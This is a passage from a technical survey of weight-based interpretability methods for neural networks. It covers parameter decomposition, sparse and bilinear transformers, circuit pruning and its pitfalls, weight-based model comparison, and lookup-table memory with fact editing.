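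They measured readability with an odd-one-out test like the one above, in which guessing would score 0.20. To test edits, they trained a separate autoencoder on each matrix's output and chose one of its features as the target. They then removed the pieces that seemed to affect the target most, and measured what share of the total change in feature activations fell on it. The last three columns compare this share with the result of removing equally many random pieces:

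| Method | Readability: GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen | Targeting vs random: GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were hardly more readable than chance, and removing the ones that seemed relevant worked no better than removing random ones. Many of VPD's pieces in Gemma were also nearly redundant. The tokens that activated two of them overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD.

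Cao and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and some of their choices may have put VPD at a disadvantage. They gave its importance penalty the same weight for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say this weight is among the settings that most often need tuning. Adjusting it automatically during training didn't help. Ignoring importance values below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, raised VPD's readability to 0.53 on GPT-2, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. VPD may therefore have been poorly tuned, but neither change closed the gap.

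The size of ASPD's advantage over VPD in editing depends on the measure. On Qwen, 5.3% of the total change fell on the target with ASPD and 2.0% with VPD, a factor of less than three, whereas the ratios of 6.7 and 0.9 suggest a factor of seven. Most of the difference between these two factors comes from the baseline, since random removals hit the target less often with ASPD than with VPD. With both methods, well over 90% of the change fell on features that the edit wasn't meant to affect, though it was spread over thousands of them.

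When Cao and colleagues trained the transcoders to tolerate random removals, which is one of VPD's central requirements, readability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. This requirement may therefore account for part of VPD's low scores, either because training under it fails at this scale or because pieces that meet it are less readable than pieces that don't have to. No test in the table measures whether ASPD's pieces can be removed in any combination, so ASPD's higher scores don't show that its pieces are more faithful to the matrix.

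### Mary and John in GPT-2

For a more detailed study, Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, splitting each into 6,144 pieces. Together, the 442,368 pieces contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the original matrices.

They used these pieces to re-examine a well-known circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified the attention heads involved and given each a role, but not the parts of the weights responsible. ASPD's pieces suggest the following steps, where "head 5.5" means head 5 in layer 5, counting from zero:

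1. Head 4.11 attends from "went" to the first "John". Its output pieces mark "went" as a token that follows a name, and one of them responds to names like "John", "James" and "Joan".
2. At the second "John", head 5.5 looks for a token that followed a name and finds "went". Head 3.0 attends to the first "John", using a query piece and a key piece that both respond mainly to "John". Each head then writes a signal that the name is a repeat.
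3. At the final "to", head 8.6 attends to the second "John". Its query piece responds to prepositions and its key piece to names and pronouns, more strongly when they repeat. One of its output pieces suppresses certain names.
4. Head 9.6 receives this signal in its queries and attends to "Mary". It then raises women's names and lowers men's names.

To find connections between heads, Cao and colleagues scored how well the direction that one piece writes matches the direction that a later piece reads, weighted by how strongly the two are active together:

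$$\text{Interact}(k,m)=\mathbb E\big[g_m\,g_k\,(r_k\cdot x)\big]\,(c_k\cdot r_m)$$

Each $g$ is 1 if its piece is switched on and 0 otherwise. The first factor depends on the text and only the second depends on the weights, as in Ameisen and colleagues' weighted links between features.

The strongest evidence comes from editing the weights. In head 5.5, removing the query piece for names and the key piece for tokens after a name eliminated the attention from the second "John" to "went". A similar edit in head 8.6 greatly weakened its attention to the repeated name. These edits show that the pieces control where the heads attend. However, Cao and colleagues scored the edits by the change in attention, not by whether the model still answered "Mary".

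The last step is also too vague to explain the answer in general. Cao and colleagues found no piece for "Mary" in head 9.6. The value piece that mattered most there responds to women in general, so it can favour "Mary" over "John", the comparison they used to measure each piece's contribution, but it couldn't distinguish "Mary" from "Anna". They studied one prompt, and acknowledge that prompts with three different names might reveal more.

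### NBC, ABC and Fox

In a second example from GPT-2, the MLP in layer 7 associates particular broadcasters with news in general. One input piece responds to text about NBC, ABC, Fox and related names. The output piece it interacts with most strongly is active in a wider range of news contexts and writes towards features for news, papers and tabloids.

The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the attention pieces. It rests on the interaction score, which ignores the nonlinear function between the two MLP matrices. That function could weaken the link or change its direction. Cao and colleagues don't report removing either piece to see whether the link disappears.

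### Specific associations and general roles

The clearest specific associations so far are from "princess" to "her", from "<" to ">", and from each of the two athletes to a sport. The news example is another if its link is confirmed. Most of the other pieces have general roles, such as attending to the previous token or recognizing a name.

Even the specific associations depend on general pieces. The route from "princess" to "her" uses the last layer's ordinary attention to the previous token. One of its MLP pieces responds to women's names but also appears in unrelated contexts, especially scientific ones. The combination of pieces makes the route specific, so a list that labels each piece wouldn't contain the association.

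VPD's small model also can't have a separate piece for each fact if it stores many of them. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, its 28 million weights outside the embedding could hold up to 56 million bits. That is about 5,600 bits for each piece in use, and a birth date takes 16. The model may store much less than this maximum.

VPD's count could also miss pieces needed only for rare facts. A piece that mattered at only one token in ten million would have an average importance of at most 0.0000001, a tenth of the cutoff, so it would be counted as unused.

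## Can a model be trained so that its weights are readable?

VPD and earlier methods start from a model trained only to predict text. Researchers can also change the training or the design to make the weights easier to read, though the model then performs somewhat worse. The most thorough attempt for language models forces nearly all weights to zero.

### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They started with dense matrices and, over the first half of training, lowered the share of nonzero entries to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the next step still updates it and may make it large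 enough to keep.

A neuron with only a few nonzero input weights can read only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so training favors keeping each concept on one coordinate instead of spreading it over hundreds. Gao and colleagues also added a dense table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens, which is as easy to read as the table $W_U W_E$ in a transformer with no layers. The sparse weights then don't have to store which token usually follows which.

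The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, to test whether the models were easier to understand. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with ".add" if a variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Its nodes are single neurons, single channels of an attention head (one coordinate of a query, key or value), and single coordinates of the residual stream as one layer reads or writes them. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A mask $m_i$ is 1 if node $i$ stays and 0 if it is fixed at its average activation over the training text, and the search minimizes

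$$L_{\text{task}}(m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The same mask applies to every prompt and position. The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Ablating just the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Lowering the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping that number fixed improved both.

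### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token's embedding. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each neuron writes to its own coordinate of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 10 reads the first coordinate through one key channel, which gives the opening mark a high attention score. It reads the second coordinate through one value channel.
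3. At the end of the string, the head's query is roughly the same for every input. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the value from it. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative one raises the single mark.

In this model, one can trace an inference through individual weights, from the token that triggers it to the token the model predicts. No method had made this possible in a dense language model.

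The description is slightly oversimplified. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on ordinary code, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Treating the query as constant therefore misses about 18% of the head's contribution. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, of which this circuit uses nine. Some of the nodes also have other functions elsewhere in the training text.

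### An error that the circuit implies

A second circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or with two, which is right if the list is inside another list. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a value channel in a layer 2 head. That head's scores are nearly equal at all positions, so it simply averages the channel over the text so far:

$$\text{depth}_i=\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i} b_j$$

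where $b_j$ is large at opening brackets and close to zero elsewhere. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. If the query is weak, nearly all the head's attention goes to a sink, a learned extra term in the softmax that contributes nothing to the output. If it is strong, the head raises the logit of the double bracket.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Let $b_j$ be 1 at an opening bracket. After 20 tokens, the average of $b_j$ is 0.05 for one bracket and 0.1 for two, so a threshold of 0.07 would tell them apart. After 40 tokens, the average for two brackets is also 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

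Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full, unpruned model. This is stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers predicted the failures from the weights and then tested them on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests but doesn't prove that they count brackets in a similar way.

Each circuit took the researchers about a day of work to describe this cleanly. They also simplified this one by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up two activations to compensate. The six channels in the description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

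### Circuits that pruning invents

In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

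Drori then tested whether the circuits describe what the full models do, in one case using a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when Rita went home,", the model should predict "she". Drori instead pruned for a circuit that predicts "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had never learned to do this, but the search still found a circuit with about 30 nodes and an accuracy above 95%. The sensible version of the task needed around ten nodes.

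The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too, because they behaved differently from the full model. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so its attention was uniform, and it worked only because its value channels were inactive on everything except names. One node activated positively on men's names in the full model but negatively on women's names after pruning. Another separated questions from statements only in the pruned model.

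The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which continue with "him". Every sentence used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly use the first method. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss found a circuit that was wrong on nearly all the same-gender sentences.

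Normalization makes such results easier to get. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization step scales up what remains, so a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can dominate the prediction. When Drori held the scaling at its values in the full model, much larger circuits were needed to reach the same loss.

These findings count against the pruning method but, as Drori also notes, are weak evidence about whether sparse training makes weights more readable. The bracket errors appeared in the full model, and the single-weight tests by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ablate one weight of an otherwise intact model, so neither result depends on pruning. Drori replaced ablated nodes with zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that it had made the circuits less faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would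 have needed around 100 nodes.

The 16-fold difference is harder to defend, because it compares the sizes of pruned circuits. Researchers working on parameter decomposition have seen similar problems in their own graphs. They propose ablating random or worst-case subsets of the other nodes, as VPD does with its pieces, instead of ablating all of them at once. It is not yet known whether sparse models keep their advantage under this test.

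### When two models share a circuit

Pruning results also depend on choices that papers often don't state. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained 416-million-parameter transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs. They compared circuits from a dense model with those from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero.

The two models' lists of their ten most important attention heads had an overlap of 0.03 when ties in the scores were broken at random. Overlap here is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. An initial measurement gave 0.67, or about eight shared heads out of ten, but many heads had tied scores and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, about the same as a random baseline.

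Low overlap doesn't prove that the two models work differently. Heads can be reordered without changing what a layer computes, so two models could contain the same mechanism in different heads. In one example that Sheng and Fu drew out in full, the two models used different components but followed a similar path from reading the premises to naming the proof step.

Some of their conclusions were more robust. In the sparse model, they ablated the nodes that were in a circuit for combined proof rules but not in the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. They recommend that every study report its extraction rule, its loss threshold, how it breaks ties, and how much overlap would be expected by chance.

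### The price of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that their nonzero weights are scattered, while chips are fastest on dense blocks of numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, using specialized circuits, but only about 60 trillion without those circuits. Gao and colleagues have not been able to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect these models ever to match the best dense ones, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3.

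They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense model and connect the two with a "bridge", a pair of maps, before every attention and MLP layer. An encoder translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's coordinates, and a decoder translates back. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

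With a bridge, a change to one readable coordinate of the sparse model becomes a change to the dense model:

$$\Delta x^{\text{dense}}=s\,\big(a_{\text{single}}-a_{\text{double}}\big)\,d$$

Here $a$ is the coordinate's activation for each kind of quotation mark, $d$ is the direction that the decoder assigns to the coordinate, and $s$ sets the strength of the change. The change made a four-layer dense model much more likely to close a string with a single mark when the string had opened with a double mark. In a second test, the researchers changed a coordinate that marks lines ending in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

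Two interventions on one small model are a modest start. A bridge also has the same limitation as a transcoder. It finds a direction in the dense model's activations that carries the type of quotation mark, but it doesn't identify the dense weights that compute it.

### MLP layers without a nonlinear function

Sparsity leaves the nonlinear function in each neuron, which is one of the main obstacles to multiplying weights through an MLP layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove it. Many recent models already use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two rows of input weights and multiplies the two results after passing one through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer keeps the multiplication and drops the function:

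$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_h (l_h\cdot x)\,(r_h\cdot x)\,c_h$$

This can still express "both at once". If $l$ is the "France" direction, $r$ is the "capital of" direction and $c$ is the "Paris" direction, the neuron writes "Paris" only when both features are present, because otherwise one factor is zero, so it doesn't need a bias.

The advantage is that one can calculate, from the weights alone, how all the neurons together affect any output direction $u$:

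$$u\cdot\text{MLP}(x)=x^{\top}Q\,x,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_h (u\cdot c_h)\,\big(l_h r_h^{\top}+r_h l_h^{\top}\big)$$

The matrix $Q$ lists how strongly each pair of inputs acts on $u$. Because it is symmetric, it splits into eigenvectors $v_i$ at right angles to one another:

$$x^{\top}Q\,x=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

If the perpendicular unit vectors $f$ and $k$ represent "France" and "capital of", the France neuron has two terms, one with eigenvector $(f+k)/\sqrt2$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and the other with eigenvector $(f-k)/\sqrt2$ and $\lambda=-\tfrac12$. If only "France" is present, the terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both features are present, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. This decomposition is exact. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) also notes that such a layer can be analysed from its weights alone.

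Pearce and colleagues first tried this on image classifiers. In a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for "5" match its top and bottom strokes, and keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In another test, the classifier had to label images by their similarity to one picture of a "1". The leading eigenvector was recognizably that picture, so the researchers could read the rule without using any images.

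Their language example is a feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. The feature responds to words like "not" and promotes words like "good". Its matrix $Q$ has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, much like the France neuron. The inputs that interact most strongly are features for negation and features that promote words like "bad". Each has almost no effect alone, but together they switch the prediction from bad to good. The activation computed from only the two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example because it was clear. For most features in models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

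The method needs a meaningful direction $u$, which the unembedding provides in a shallow model. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders, so they still needed text. Eigenvectors are also at right angles to each other, so they can't match features in superposition any better than singular vectors can.

### Comparing whole models by their weights

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extend the idea to attention by replacing softmax with the product of two sets of attention scores. The whole model is then a polynomial in its inputs. One can calculate how similar two such models $A$ and $B$ are without running either on any data:

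$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[A(x)\cdot B(x)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert A(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\,\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}}$$

The averages are over random vectors $x$ drawn from a normal distribution, and for polynomials they can be computed exactly from the weights. The result is 1 only if the two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. Reordering the neurons, or rewriting the queries and keys without changing the function, therefore doesn't affect the result, whereas comparing the weights directly would make the rewritten model look different.

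To show why this is useful, the researchers trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the picture. It did so 96% of the time, and its outputs on pictures without the diamond hardly changed. The similarity score detected the change without any picture of the diamond, most clearly in the part of the model that produces "9". But the score only shows that a model has changed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have demonstrated much less about finding the components responsible, and their largest language model has two layers. Random vectors may also give weight to behaviour that no real text would trigger.

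These designs reduce training efficiency far less than sparsity does. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained models with about 500 million parameters and found that the fully bilinear version needed around 4% more text to reach the same loss. Almost all of that increase came from attention. The comparison isn't exact, since bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters and the existing software favours softmax, so Riggs puts the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better. Although such models are analysable, Riggs has not yet succeeded in interpreting one even as large as the smallest GPT-2.

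### Storing associations in a table

A third approach takes some associations out of the weight matrices and puts them where researchers can look them up. Nanda and colleagues had suggested treating the early MLP layers, which turn names into attributes, as a lookup table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, gave a model an actual one. Their design, DeepSeek's Engram, takes the last two and the last three tokens at each position and uses them as addresses in a large table of learned vectors. If $e$ is the vector it retrieves and $h$ is the residual stream, the table contributes

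$$\alpha\,W_V e,\qquad \alpha=\sigma\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

This leaves out a small final step that mixes neighbouring positions. The function $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1, so the model can ignore an entry that doesn't fit the context.

Cheng and colleagues' main model has 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. They compared it with a model of the same size that used those parameters for additional MLP blocks. The table raised scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%, but added only 1.9 and 0.2 points on two sets of factual questions, so it evidently does more than store facts. They argue that the table saves the early layers from piecing together names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and they found that layer 5 of their model resembled layer 12 of the comparison model.

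The table's addresses are readable, unlike anything in an MLP layer, because anyone can work out from a text which rows the model will retrieve. In "The capital of France is", the model retrieves the entry for "capital of France" at the token "France", and that entry may well hold something about Paris. But "France's capital" has different entries, so the table is organized by wording rather than by fact.

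The contents are much less readable. There are about a quadrillion possible three-token sequences, far too many to give each its own row, so the design assigns rows by a fixed scrambling rule, and unrelated phrases share them. To reduce the effect of this sharing, it looks up eight rows for each sequence and joins them. Each row is a learned vector like any other. *User as Engram* (2026), which writes users' personal facts into such tables, finds that even a row written to produce one word doesn't simply equal that word's direction in the unembedding.

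### Editing the table

Editing works better than reading. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, begin much as ROME does, but they look for one change to the table's output that produces the new answer under several wordings of the fact. Then they have to divide the change among the rows that those wordings retrieve. If $A$ records which wording uses which row, $B$ holds the desired changes and $u_j$ is the update to row $j$, they minimize

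$$\lVert AU-B\rVert^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

where $U$ stacks the updates. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common phrases, because many unrelated texts use them. Suppose that a single wording retrieves "capital of France" with a penalty of 0.1 and "of France" with a penalty of 1. The first entry then receives 83% of the desired change and the second only 8%.

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits one batch after another in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar table:

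| Method | New answer on the edited prompt | On new wordings | Unrelated facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Best method that edits MLP weights | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The changes are easy to locate. Undoing the updates for one fact removed nearly all of that edit's effect, whereas undoing the same number of random updates had no effect. Some of the remaining failures come from the addresses. About 2% of new wordings retrieved no edited row, and these accounted for half of the errors on new wordings.

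Cai and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as recent models with related designs, so this approach, unlike sparse training, is already in wide use. Their results don't show that the old facts were stored in the table, just as a successful ROME edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. They do cite an experiment on Engram in which switching off the table severely damaged factual recall but largely spared the model's ability to use information in the prompt. The table therefore matters for facts in general, but the experiment doesn't show which rows produced a given answer before the edit.
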